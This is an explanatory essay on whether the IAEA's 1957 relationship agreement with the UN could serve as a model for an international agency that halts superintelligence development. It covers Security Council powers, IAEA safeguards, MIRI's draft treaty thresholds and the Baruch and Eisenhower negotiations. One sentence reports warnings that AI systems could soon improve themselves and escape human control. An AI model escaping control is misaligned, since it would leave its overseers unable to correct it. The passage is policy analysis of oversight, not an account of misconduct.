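# The IAEA's relationship agreement with the United Nations as a template for an AI halt agency

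## The IAEA, the United Nations and the idea of an AI halt agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States founded it through its own treaty, the Statute, which came into force on 29 July 1957. Later that year the agency and the United Nations (UN) concluded a relationship agreement, a treaty that sets out how the UN and another organization report to, consult and assist each other. The agreement preserved the IAEA's autonomy and required it to report to the UN, including to the Security Council when a state breaks its obligations. The IAEA's *United Nations system* page still describes the agency as an "autonomous international organization within the United Nations system".

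Some researchers, politicians and campaigners want states to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Somebody would have to check that states complied, and the IAEA is the obvious precedent because it is a permanent technical inspectorate for a dangerous technology that also has civilian uses. The founders of a similar body for AI, a halt agency, would have to decide what relationship, if any, it should have with the UN. Whether the IAEA's 1957 agreement with the UN is a good template depends first on what the UN can do with a report that a state has cheated.

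### What the General Assembly and the Security Council can do

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost any international matter and make recommendations to states or to the Security Council. Recommendations on peace and security require a two-thirds majority, and states are free to ignore even unanimous ones. The Assembly has final authority over the UN's budget, but on security it must defer to the Council. While the Council is dealing with a dispute, the Assembly may not make recommendations about it unless the Council asks (Article 12), and it must refer any security question that calls for action to the Council (Article 11).

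The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. In Article 25 every UN member, including those without a seat on the Council, agrees to "accept and carry out" its decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter, and it uses them in steps. It first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists (Article 39). It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers those inadequate, it may turn to armed force (Article 42). The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council could treat an illegal AI training run as one if enough of its members wished. The Council has no customs service or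 police of its own, and member states carry out its decisions, directly and through the international agencies to which they belong (Article 48).

Under Article 27, a substantive decision needs nine votes, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. Any permanent member can therefore veto it by voting no, though by long practice an abstention does not block it. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members. The Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully under Chapter VI. No such rule covers Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto sanctions against itself.

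### Four ways for an organization to stand to the UN

A subsidiary organ has the closest tie to the United Nations. The General Assembly and the Security Council may each create the subsidiary organs they need (Articles 22 and 29 of the UN Charter), and UNICEF, the children's fund, is one of the Assembly's. This is the quickest route because it needs no new treaty. However, an inspectorate under the Assembly would be weak, because the Assembly has no right of entry and cannot give an organ a right it lacks itself.

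A specialized agency, such as the World Health Organization, has its own founding treaty, member states and budget. Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter provide for such agencies in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". Each agency makes an agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the Assembly must approve it. The Economic and Social Council then co-ordinates the agencies' work through consultation and recommendations, and the Assembly examines their administrative budgets.

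The IAEA also has its own treaty, members and budget, yet it is not a specialized agency. Takis Papadimitropoulos, who ran the agency's inter-agency affairs section, wrote in *Co-operative networks for international development* in 1987 that the main reason is that the IAEA's work extends to safeguarding materials that states could use to make nuclear weapons. For that reason, he wrote, the agency has a direct link to the General Assembly and reports to the Security Council when questions within the Council's competence arise. The United Nations organization chart of March 2025 lists the IAEA among eight "related organizations", together with the International Criminal Court, the World Trade Organization and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Their duties to the UN differ considerably. According to the notes to an older United Nations chart, the IAEA and the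 OPCW report to both the Security Council and the Assembly, while the World Trade Organization has no obligation to report to the Assembly. Calling a future AI body a "related organization" would therefore settle very little, because its relationship with the UN would depend on the terms of its particular agreement.

Finally, an organization can operate without a formal tie to the UN. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspects nuclear material in European Union member states. Its mandate largely coincides with the IAEA's, but Papadimitropoulos counted it among the organizations outside the UN family. It deals with the IAEA directly, under a 1973 safeguards agreement and a broader 1975 co-operation agreement.

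### The IAEA's three organs and its safeguards

Under the IAEA Statute, the General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, meets once a year. It approves the budget and elects 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors. It also approves the agency's reports to the UN, except reports that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, which the Board sends on its own authority.

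The Board of Governors runs the agency. The outgoing Board gives 13 seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, with at least one for every region, and the Conference fills the rest. The leading nuclear powers are therefore always on the Board, but none has a veto. The Board sets the amount of the budget by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast and decides most other business by a simple majority.

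The third organ is the secretariat, led by a Director General who answers to the Board. The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval. The Director General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency, and member states agree not to try to influence them.

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. As in an audit, a state keeps records of its material and reports them to the agency, which examines the design of the facilities, compares the records with what it can measure, and sends inspectors. Article XII of the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need to account for the material. An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If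 the Board confirms the breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board's own penalties are limited to cutting off the agency's assistance, asking for the return of materials and equipment, and recommending that the Conference suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

In 1957 the IAEA's safeguards covered only a few sites, because they applied only to projects that the agency assisted and activities that states chose to place under them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, gave the agency most of the inspection work it has today. Each party without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire them and to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities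 under safeguards. The treaty containing this prohibition is therefore separate from the older one that set up the inspectorate. The founders of a halt agency could copy that division or put the prohibition and the inspectorate in a single treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, from the duty to accept safeguards. The IAEA has therefore carried out nearly all of its compulsory inspections in countries without a veto. A halt agency could not start with such countries, because the two countries furthest ahead in AI, the United States and China, both have a veto.

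### What a halt agency would do

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence with present methods is likely to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the daily work of a halt agency fairly concretely.

Much of the agency's work would be tracking chips. Developers train the most capable AI models on large clusters of specialized processors, which very few firms can make. NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML builds. An agency could track chips from the factory onwards, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Under the draft, states would move every cluster with more capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) into facilities open to monitoring.

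The agency would also check training runs against a training threshold, a limit on the computation a developer may use to train a model. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. MIRI proposes monitoring runs above 10²² FLOP and banning training above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for post-training, the further training of an existing model. The limit on chips supports this ban, because a cluster small enough to escape registration is too slow to get far past it. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, a run would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban in about two years, and real runs are slower than the peak.

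These limits are low. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling, starting with GPT-4. A halt on these terms would therefore forbid new training runs of a size that companies have been carrying out for years. The limits are set this low because better algorithms get the same ability out of less computation, so any fixed limit becomes more permissive over time. The IAEA can keep using the same figure for plutonium, 8 kilograms, because physics fixes roughly how much a bomb takes, but a halt agency would have to keep revising its threshold. MIRI would also have the agency restrict research into methods that sharply reduce the computation needed.

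Inspection would partly follow nuclear and chemical practice. A developer planning a run above the monitoring threshold would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation involved. Inspectors could examine the material on site and pause the run if something alarmed them. States could also request short-notice "challenge inspections" of a facility they suspected. If inspectors could not establish what a facility's chips were doing, it would have to close.

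If the agency suspected a state of a violation, that state would have five days to answer. Under the draft, the consequences could range from extra monitoring to sanctions, an appeal to the Security Council and, as a last resort, targeted military action.

### Who has called for a halt

The best-known appeal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Soon after the release, the institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in its newsletter. The signatories it named include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and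 Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, who both have long experience of American security policy.

In early September 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and the United Kingdom. Later that month, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that American lawmakers had presented a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department to police the industry. National laws like these would bind companies in one country but not those in rival countries, which is the usual argument for a treaty.

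Governments acting together have asked for less than a halt. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, 22 of them signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. No leader of a permanent member of the Security Council was among the initial signatories, though others could still join. Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the meeting came amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) recounts that the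 three asked for international co-operation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump had already rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports.

As of December 2026, there is no treaty to halt superintelligence, and so no halt agency. In the nuclear precedent, the IAEA's Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, which "may" then impose measures but does not have to. Nuclear diplomacy has often had years to work, whereas a large training run can finish within months. Drafters of a halt treaty would need to decide whom the agency tells when it finds a violation, and who must then act.

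## What the 1957 agreement provides

The relationship agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and the UN, and no government signed or ratified it. The IAEA's General Conference approved it on 23 October 1957 and the UN General Assembly on 14 November, the day it came into force. The full text, in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), has 24 articles. More than half of them deal with routine co-operation, such as how to avoid collecting the same statistics twice. The others settle how independent the agency is, what it must report, what the UN may ask of it and what information it may keep confidential.

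### Independence "under the aegis" of the UN

In Article I, the UN recognizes the IAEA as the agency "under the aegis of the United Nations" responsible for international activities in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, "as specified in this Agreement". That qualification means the UN's aegis, or sponsorship, gives it only the powers set out in the later articles. The second paragraph of Article I provides that the agency will function under its own Statute as an "autonomous international organization" in a working relationship with the UN.

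In return, the agency recognizes the UN's responsibility for international peace and security. It also promises to follow the purposes and principles of the UN Charter, and to conform with UN policies that further "safeguarded world-wide disarmament". This last promise is the vaguest in the agreement, because the text does not specify which UN organ makes the policies or who decides whether the agency has complied.

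Article I preserves the UN's own rights and responsibilities over atomic energy under the Charter, so the General Assembly can still debate the subject and set up committees on it. An earlier draft had made the IAEA only "primarily" responsible. The negotiators dropped the word and recorded in an exchange of letters that the agency would have "the leading position".

### Reports to the Assembly and the Council

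Under Article III, the agency reports on its activities to every regular session of the General Assembly. The Director General does this by addressing the Assembly in person each year, as Papadimitropoulos describes. The agency also reports to the Economic and Social Council and other UN organs on matters within their fields. Under Article IV, the UN Secretary-General reports to the UN on the two organizations' common activities and sends the agency a copy of any written report he circulates on them.

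The agency reports to the Security Council "when appropriate" rather than every year, and must notify it whenever the agency's work raises a question within the Council's competence. This duty covers more than violations of safeguards agreements. An attack on a safeguarded reactor, for instance, violates no such agreement but is a matter of peace and security. According to Papadimitropoulos, the agency had received only one request to report to the Council by 1987, and it concerned such an attack, Israel's 1981 strike on a research reactor in Iraq.

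Under a separate paragraph of Article III, the agency "shall report" to both the Security Council and the General Assembly "any case of non-compliance". This paragraph omits the words "when appropriate" and makes no exception for minor breaches. However, it takes its meaning of non-compliance from Article XII.C of the Statute, which does not define the term either, so the grounds for a finding of non-compliance remain vague.

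### What the UN may ask for

The agreement gives the UN several ways to raise matters with the agency but almost no power to direct it. Under Article V, the agency must "consider" any resolution about it that the General Assembly or one of the UN's councils adopts. If the UN asks, the agency must also report what it or its members did as a result. The agency would satisfy the article by reporting that its Board of Governors had discussed the resolution and decided to do nothing.

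Under the 1957 agreement, this applies even to Security Council resolutions, since Article V makes no distinction between the UN's councils. The Council cannot use the agreement to give the IAEA an order, but its decisions under the Charter bind UN member states, so it can order the governments that sit on the IAEA's Board.

Article VIII lets each organization propose agenda items to the other. If the UN proposes one, the Director General must put it on the provisional agenda of the General Conference, the Board or another suitable organ. The article does not require that organ to keep the item or decide anything about it. The Secretary-General must bring the agency's proposals to the attention of the Assembly or the relevant council. The agency can therefore raise a matter with the Security Council without first finding that a state has broken its obligations.

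Each side may also attend the other's meetings (Article VII). The Secretary-General may attend the Board and the General Conference and take part, without a vote, in matters of common interest. The Director General has a similar right in the Assembly's committees, but may attend the Security Council only if the Council invites him.

Article IX gives the UN its strongest claim on the agency. If the Security Council asks, the agency must furnish "such information and assistance as may be required" for maintaining or restoring peace. This duty has no qualifier like the one in Article VI, under which the agency supplies special studies to the UN only "to the extent practicable". Papadimitropoulos gives examples of this milder kind of request, including reports the agency prepared for a 1968 conference of states without nuclear weapons. Only the Security Council can invoke Article IX, but it could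 ask for a good deal because the agreement does not define "assistance".

The UN has little control over the agency's money. Under Article XVI, the agency sends its annual budget to the UN, and the General Assembly may make recommendations on its "administrative aspects". The Assembly could suggest a common accounting format, for example, but the article gives it no authority over how many inspectors the agency employs. The agency also agrees to follow the UN's standard financial practices as far as is "practicable and appropriate". Its income does not pass through the UN. Under Article XIV of the IAEA Statute, the Board divides the agency's administrative costs, including those of safeguards, among its own member states. The General Conference sets the scale of contributions, guided by the principles behind the UN's scale.

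Several other articles oblige the agency to consult or inform the UN. The agency takes part in the committee through which the Secretary-General co-ordinates the heads of UN bodies (Article XI). Papadimitropoulos wrote that in the 1980s this committee met two or three times a year and dealt with matters unrelated to uranium, such as the drought in Africa. The agency must also tell the UN before it concludes a formal agreement with another intergovernmental organization (Article XX), but does not need the UN's permission. The two secretariats work closely together (Article XII) and try not to duplicate each other's facilities, statistics, technical assistance or publicity (Articles XIII to XV and XVII).

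### Confidential information

Safeguards inspectors learn things that governments and companies want to keep confidential, such as the layout of an enrichment plant. Under Article II, neither the IAEA nor the UN has to hand over information if, "in its judgement", doing so would betray the confidence of a member or of whoever supplied it. The agency can therefore decide for itself whether to refuse a request for such information from the General Assembly or the UN Secretariat.

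The agency cannot refuse a Security Council request under Article IX on grounds of confidentiality, because Article II is "subject to the provisions of Article IX". The agreement permits the UN to restrict access to confidential material but does not require it to. The Council's fifteen members might include a rival of the inspected state, and nothing in the agreement prevents that rival from reading the material.

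The agency has also promised confidentiality to the states it inspects. Its safeguards agreements with parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty are based on a model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 5 of the model, the agency may not pass what it learns to "any State, organization or person". The paragraph makes exceptions for the Board, for staff who need the information for their work, and for summaries that the Board publishes with the consent of the states concerned, but it makes none for the Security Council.

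This conflicts with Article IX, but only in part. Paragraph 19 of the same model allows the Board to report to the Council when it cannot rule out that a state has diverted material, so a state that signs has accepted that some information will reach the Council. The conflict remains when the Council requests information before the Board has found anything. An inspected state could argue that the agency's later and more specific promise of secrecy should prevail, and the Council could reply that the agency had accepted Article IX fifteen years before the model existed.

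### The Court, pensions and travel documents

One practical benefit of the agency's tie to the UN is access to advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice, which are formal but non-binding answers to legal questions. The Statute lets the General Conference and the Board request these opinions, but only with the UN General Assembly's authorization. In Article X of the agreement, the UN promised to arrange that authorization. The General Assembly gave it on the day it approved the agreement, and its *Resolutions Adopted Without Reference to a Committee* (1957) records both decisions.

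The authorization does not let the agency ask the Court about its own relationship with the UN or with the specialized agencies. The agreement also contains no procedure for settling disputes between the two organizations. If they disagreed about whether a request from the Security Council fell within Article IX, the agency could not take the question to the Court, but the Assembly or the Council could, because Article 96 of the Charter allows either of them to ask about any legal question.

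Under Article XVIII, the UN and the IAEA work towards common terms of employment to avoid competing for staff and to let people move between them without losing seniority or pension rights. The IAEA joined the UN's pension fund on 1 October 1958. Although the IAEA is not a specialized agency, the fund's rules treat it "as if it were a specialized agency". The difference in status that takes up much of Article I hardly matters for purposes like this one.

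Article XIX entitles the agency's staff to use the UN laissez-passer, a travel document the UN issues to its own officials. Many states accept it under a convention on the UN's privileges and immunities. The document helps inspectors cross borders, but their right to inspect comes from the safeguards agreement with each state. It also makes the agency depend on the UN in a small way. The Director General applies for the documents to the UN's office in Geneva, and under an arrangement of June 1958 either side may end the service with six months' notice.

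### Amendment, and the duties that do not depend on the agreement

The UN and the agency must agree on any amendment, which takes effect once the General Conference and the General Assembly have both approved it (Article XXIII). The Security Council has no role in amendments, so no permanent member could veto one, even if it changed the agency's duties towards the Council. The Secretary-General and the Director General can make working arrangements between themselves (Article XXII), and the two organizations consult about registering treaties (Article XXI). The agreement has no withdrawal clause.

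Many of the IAEA's most important duties would remain without the 1957 agreement because the agency's Statute imposes them. Article XVI authorizes the Board to conclude a relationship agreement with the UN, with the General Conference's approval, and requires the agreement to provide for the agency to submit reports to the UN and consider UN resolutions. Other articles impose the reporting duties directly.

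| Duty of the agency | In the 1957 agreement | In the Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the General Assembly every year | Article III | Article III.B.4 |
| Notify the Security Council of questions within its competence | Article III | Article III.B.4 |
| Report to the Economic and Social Council and other organs | Article III | Article III.B.5 |
| Report non-compliance to the Security Council and the Assembly | Article III | Article XII.C |
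| Conform with UN policies on safeguarded disarmament | Article I | Article III.B.1 |
| Consider UN resolutions and report on the outcome | Article V | Article XVI.B, as a term that the agreement must include |
| Give the Security Council information and assistance on request | Article IX | None |
| Put the UN's proposals on the provisional agenda | Article VIII | None |
| Submit the budget for the Assembly's recommendations | Article XVI | None |

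The Board would still have to report violations to the Security Council if the 1957 agreement ended, because the Statute requires it. Removing that duty would require amending the Statute, which takes a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all member states. Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, the agency also keeps its own powers after notifying the Council, so it can continue to act on a case without waiting for the Council.

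Where the agreement repeats duties from the Statute, it makes the agency owe them to the UN as well, including its reports. The Statute contains only the promises of the IAEA's member states to one another, and the UN is not a party to it. The agreement's main addition on security is Article IX, because under the Statute alone the Security Council would depend on whatever the agency chose or was obliged to report.

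### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Suppose inspectors take dust samples at a workshop that a state has never declared, and a laboratory finds particles of enriched uranium in them. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009) divides what follows under Article XII.C of the Statute into five steps. He knew the early steps firsthand because he once headed the IAEA's safeguards department.

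Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General through the deputy who runs the safeguards department. The Director General must "thereupon transmit the report" to the Board of Governors, and the Statute gives him no right to hold it back. Some judgement is still unavoidable, because inspectors constantly find minor inconsistencies, most of which a state can clear up quickly. When lesser problems accumulate, such as repeated delays in getting access, Goldschmidt would let the safeguards department and the Director General decide when the Board should get a report on the state.

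The secretariat's choice of words has caused trouble here. Iran argued that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it to the Security Council in 2006, because the inspectors had never concluded that it was in "non-compliance". Goldschmidt considers this plainly wrong, because the Director General's report had described breaches of Iran's "obligation to comply", which Goldschmidt thinks means the same thing. He wanted the IAEA's lawyers to rebut Iran's argument officially. As a remedy, he proposed that the Board treat every special report on a single state as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General expressly stated otherwise.

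In the third step, the Board decides whether to make a formal finding of non-compliance. It does not have to make one, even if the Director General has reported what is legally a breach. Most of the discretion in the procedure lies in this step. In the mid-2000s, for example, the Board declined to find South Korea or Egypt in non-compliance, although both had failed to declare nuclear material and activities.

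Experts disagree about whether that was right. Goldschmidt argues that the Board must find a state non-compliant if it fails to declare nuclear material over a long period or conceals it deliberately. By that standard both South Korea and Egypt were non-compliant, and he thinks the Board spared South Korea partly for political reasons. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, reserves the term for a material breach, one that goes to the purpose of the agreement and is serious enough to deserve the Security Council's attention. In his view, a failure to declare material creates a presumption against the state, but the state can rebut it by showing, for instance, that its regulator was badly trained or lacked independence. Carlson saw such failings in both countries.

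Goldschmidt's test is easier to apply and would leave less room for favouritism, but Carlson's is closer to how the Board has behaved. The Statute has no definition, so it cannot settle the matter.

If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to remedy the non-compliance "forthwith" (the fourth step) and report it to the UN and the IAEA's members (the fifth). In practice, the Board adopts a resolution asking the Director General to send the report on its behalf. The Board can make the finding, the call and the report together or separately, and the Statute sets no deadline for the report.

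That omission can cause long delays. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Council until 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later. The report required a second resolution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The Board can also choose the tone of its report. In 2004 it reported Libya "for information purposes only" and commended it for giving up its weapons programme.

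### When the agency cannot tell

Inspectors are unlikely to catch a state building a bomb. Under paragraph 30 of the model safeguards agreement, the technical result of their work is an amount of "material unaccounted for" in each area, with the limits of its accuracy. A shortfall might come from theft, measurement error or residue left in the pipes. If the Board could act only on proof of diversion, a state could protect itself by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

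Paragraph 19 of the model deals with this problem. It applies if the Board, after examining what the Director General has reported, finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to nuclear weapons. The Board can therefore act without finding that the state diverted anything. It may make the reports provided for in Article XII.C and take the other measures in that article where they apply. It must first take into account how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

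Paragraph 19 covers all nuclear material that the state should have placed under safeguards, whether or not the state declared it. Otherwise, as Carlson points out, a state could escape the ban on weapons by never declaring the material.

Other paragraphs of the model prevent a state from using legal procedure to gain time. The Board can call for any step that is "essential and urgent" for verification, and the state must take it without delay, even during a formal dispute (paragraph 18). States can take most disputes about their safeguards agreements to an arbitral tribunal, but not disputes about the Board's findings under paragraph 19 or any action that follows from them (paragraph 22). A state may ask the Board to consider its view of what the agreement means and may take part in that discussion (paragraph 21), but the Board makes the final decision.

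Carlson thinks the Board should conclude that a state diverted uranium only if the evidence makes diversion more likely than not; uncertainty alone is not enough. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the agency must investigate it seriously. But a state commits a material breach if it refuses to co-operate and makes no good-faith effort to satisfy the inspectors another way. The Board can then find non-compliance without deciding where the uranium went. This seems right, since requiring proof of diversion in such cases would reward the states that obstructed most thoroughly. MIRI's draft treaty has a similar rule for facilities whose chips inspectors cannot account for.

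Article XII.C provides that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, whereas paragraph 19 provides that it "may". Carlson argues that the negotiators of the model wrote "may" to confirm that the Board could report on strong suspicion, because they expected that the agency would rarely be able to prove diversion. In his view, they still meant the Board to report any non-compliance it found. A government that wanted to keep a case away from the Security Council could, however, read "may" as permission not to report.

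His evidence is a history of the negotiations that American participants compiled, drawing on official records that are not public. Participants from other countries reviewed it before it was finished, so it is better evidence than one delegation's recollection, but it is no substitute for the records themselves. In any case, the difference between "shall" and "may" matters less in practice than the wording suggests, because even the strict duty begins only after a majority of the Board has voted for a finding, and a majority that wants to avoid a report can decline to make a finding.

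### The agency's penalties and the Council's freedom

The penalties that the Board can impose itself reflect the IAEA's original role as a supplier of nuclear assistance. Article XII.C calls the offender the "recipient State" and gives it a reasonable time to correct the violation. If it fails to do so, the Board can require it to return the agency's materials and equipment. That might hurt a country whose research reactor runs on fuel obtained through the agency, but a country that built an enrichment plant with its own engineers and uranium has very little to return.

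Suspension from membership is no stronger a deterrent. It requires a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, and the state loses only its rights as a member. Inspections should continue, because under paragraph 26 of the model, a safeguards agreement stays in force for as long as the state is a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is also a weakness, because a state can end its safeguards agreement by leaving the treaty.

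*IAEA and International Safeguards*, a 1977 review by the US Office of Technology Assessment, observes that the agency has no police powers and cannot prevent a state from diverting nuclear material. The agency can detect and report a diversion, but any serious pressure on the state has to come from other governments or the Security Council.

The 1957 agreement does not oblige the Council to act on a report, or even to debate it, vote or reply to the agency. PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) reported in October 2026 that the Council had met to discuss Iran after the Board's referral, but the agreement did not require that meeting. The Council has no duties to the agency that match the agency's duties to it under Articles III and IX. The closest equivalent is the Secretary-General's duty under Article VIII to bring the agency's proposed agenda items to the Council's attention.

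The agreement could hardly have obliged the Security Council to act, because the Council's powers and voting rules come from the UN Charter. An agreement that needs only the approval of the General Assembly and the IAEA's General Conference cannot alter them. Creating such a duty would require either a change to the Charter or a prior binding commitment by the Council itself.

Goldschmidt has argued for the second course. He wants the Council to adopt two general resolutions before any particular case arises. The first would apply to a state that announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the IAEA had found it in non-compliance. It would declare the withdrawal a threat to international peace and security and require the state to surrender all the materials and equipment it had received under its safeguards agreements. The second would apply to a state that was found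 in non-compliance and did not co-operate fully with the agency. It would require the state to temporarily suspend its most sensitive activities, chiefly uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. A majority vote at the IAEA could then trigger a binding obligation without a new Council decision. The Council could adopt both resolutions without changing the 1957 agreement, provided that no permanent member vetoed them.

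## Why the agreement took this form

In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that a state should face punishment for cheating without a fresh vote in the Security Council. The Soviet Union refused. When governments were founding the IAEA ten years later, they left the veto alone and argued instead about whether the agency would answer to the UN, and to which part of it.

### The Baruch Plan

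In January 1946 the General Assembly's first resolution set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. Its members were the Security Council states and Canada. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented his government's plan. Under it, an international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. The treaty would set penalties for specific offences, such as seizing one of the authority's plants, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender.

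The Soviet Union objected that the plan required other countries to open their territory to the authority first, while the United States kept its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and discuss controls separately. He also refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union's opponents had a majority in every UN body, so the veto was its only protection against being outvoted.

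On 30 December 1946 the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No treaty followed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb. It had been working on one throughout the talks, so it might well have rejected any plan that would have stopped that work.

Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee had produced the report behind the plan, thought Baruch had picked a needless fight over the veto. In Acheson's view, if a great power broke the treaty, other countries would have to decide whether to go to war, and no voting rule would change that. The most a control system could offer was clear and early warning. The IAEA's founders ended up much closer to Acheson's position than to Baruch's.

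### Eisenhower's smaller proposal

President Eisenhower avoided the problem of punishment by proposing a less ambitious scheme. On 8 December 1953 he told the General Assembly that the nuclear powers should hand over some of their uranium and fissionable material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956) records that he recommended the scheme because states could start it without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of setting up worldwide inspection. He did not explicitly mention safeguards, but he did specify that the agency should be "under the aegis" of the UN, and Article I of the 1957 agreement repeats that phrase.

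Early American designs gave the agency very few obligations to the United Nations. *Preliminary Outline of an International Atomic Energy Agency*, an undated document that the US government kept secret at the time, proposed that the agency would consult UN bodies whose work touched on its own and report to them "from time to time". The version that the United States gave the Soviet ambassador on 19 March 1954 went a little further, proposing that the agency would report to the Security Council and the General Assembly whenever either asked.

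The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, mostly ignored this outline. He wanted the nuclear powers to renounce the use of atomic weapons first. He also pointed out that power reactors produce weapons material as a by-product, so an agency that spread reactors would add to the world's supply of it. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, observe in *Atoms for Peace* that Molotov had vividly explained why such an agency needed safeguards.

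In its first comments on the agency's form, in September 1954, the Soviet government asked that no state have a privileged position in the agency and that any question affecting the security of member states go to the Security Council. It agreed with the United States that the agency should report to the Council and the Assembly. Two months later it accused the Americans of going back on this. The United States had sponsored an Assembly resolution that, according to the Soviet government, would make the IAEA a specialized agency that did not answer to the Assembly or, where appropriate, to the Council. The resolution the Assembly unanimously adopted did not settle the matter, and suggested only that the agency negotiate "an appropriate form of agreement" with the UN once it existed.

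### The eight-power and twelve-power drafts

Without waiting for Moscow, the United States drafted a Statute with seven friendly governments that had either nuclear programmes or uranium: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Portugal and South Africa. They sent it to the Soviet Union in July 1955 and to all members of the UN and its specialized agencies on 22 August. Bechhoefer and Stein quote Morehead Patterson, then the chief American negotiator, who found that the comments concentrated on a few points, including the agency's relationship to the UN, the composition of the Board of Governors and the control of the budget.

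By then the Soviet Union wanted to join. In July 1955 it offered to deposit 50 kilograms of fissionable material once states had agreed to create the agency, and on 1 October it accepted the eight-power draft as a basis for negotiation. Although it had repeated in July that no state should be privileged, in October it asked for the permanent members of the Security Council to have permanent seats on the agency's Board.

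The eight powers invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to join them, and the twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. The Soviet delegation arrived with a proposal to put the agency under the "control and supervision" of the General Assembly and the Security Council, according to *Report of the Chairman, United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* (Wadsworth, 1956). James Wadsworth, who led the American delegation, wrote the report in confidence for the Secretary of State.

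His vote count helps explain the Soviet proposal. He expected the Board to have 23 members, at least 13 of which would work with the United States. The Soviet Union would therefore lose any contested vote on the Board, where nobody had a veto, but it could block any decision of the Security Council. It was trying to make the whole agency subject to the veto, ten years after the Americans' 1946 attempt to exempt punishment from it.

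During the talks the Soviet delegation dropped the demand and accepted reporting duties that the United States and India had proposed together. These were much the same as the duties in the final Statute. The US State Department's *Draft Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956), the text on which the twelve agreed, describes the Security Council as "the organ bearing the main responsibility" for peace and security, but leaves the agency its own powers. The Soviet Union thus got written recognition of the Council's primacy, while the United States kept an agency that could act by itself. Wadsworth assured the Secretary of State that the agency would consider recommendations from UN organs but would not have to take direction from them.

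### Specialized agency, or something closer?

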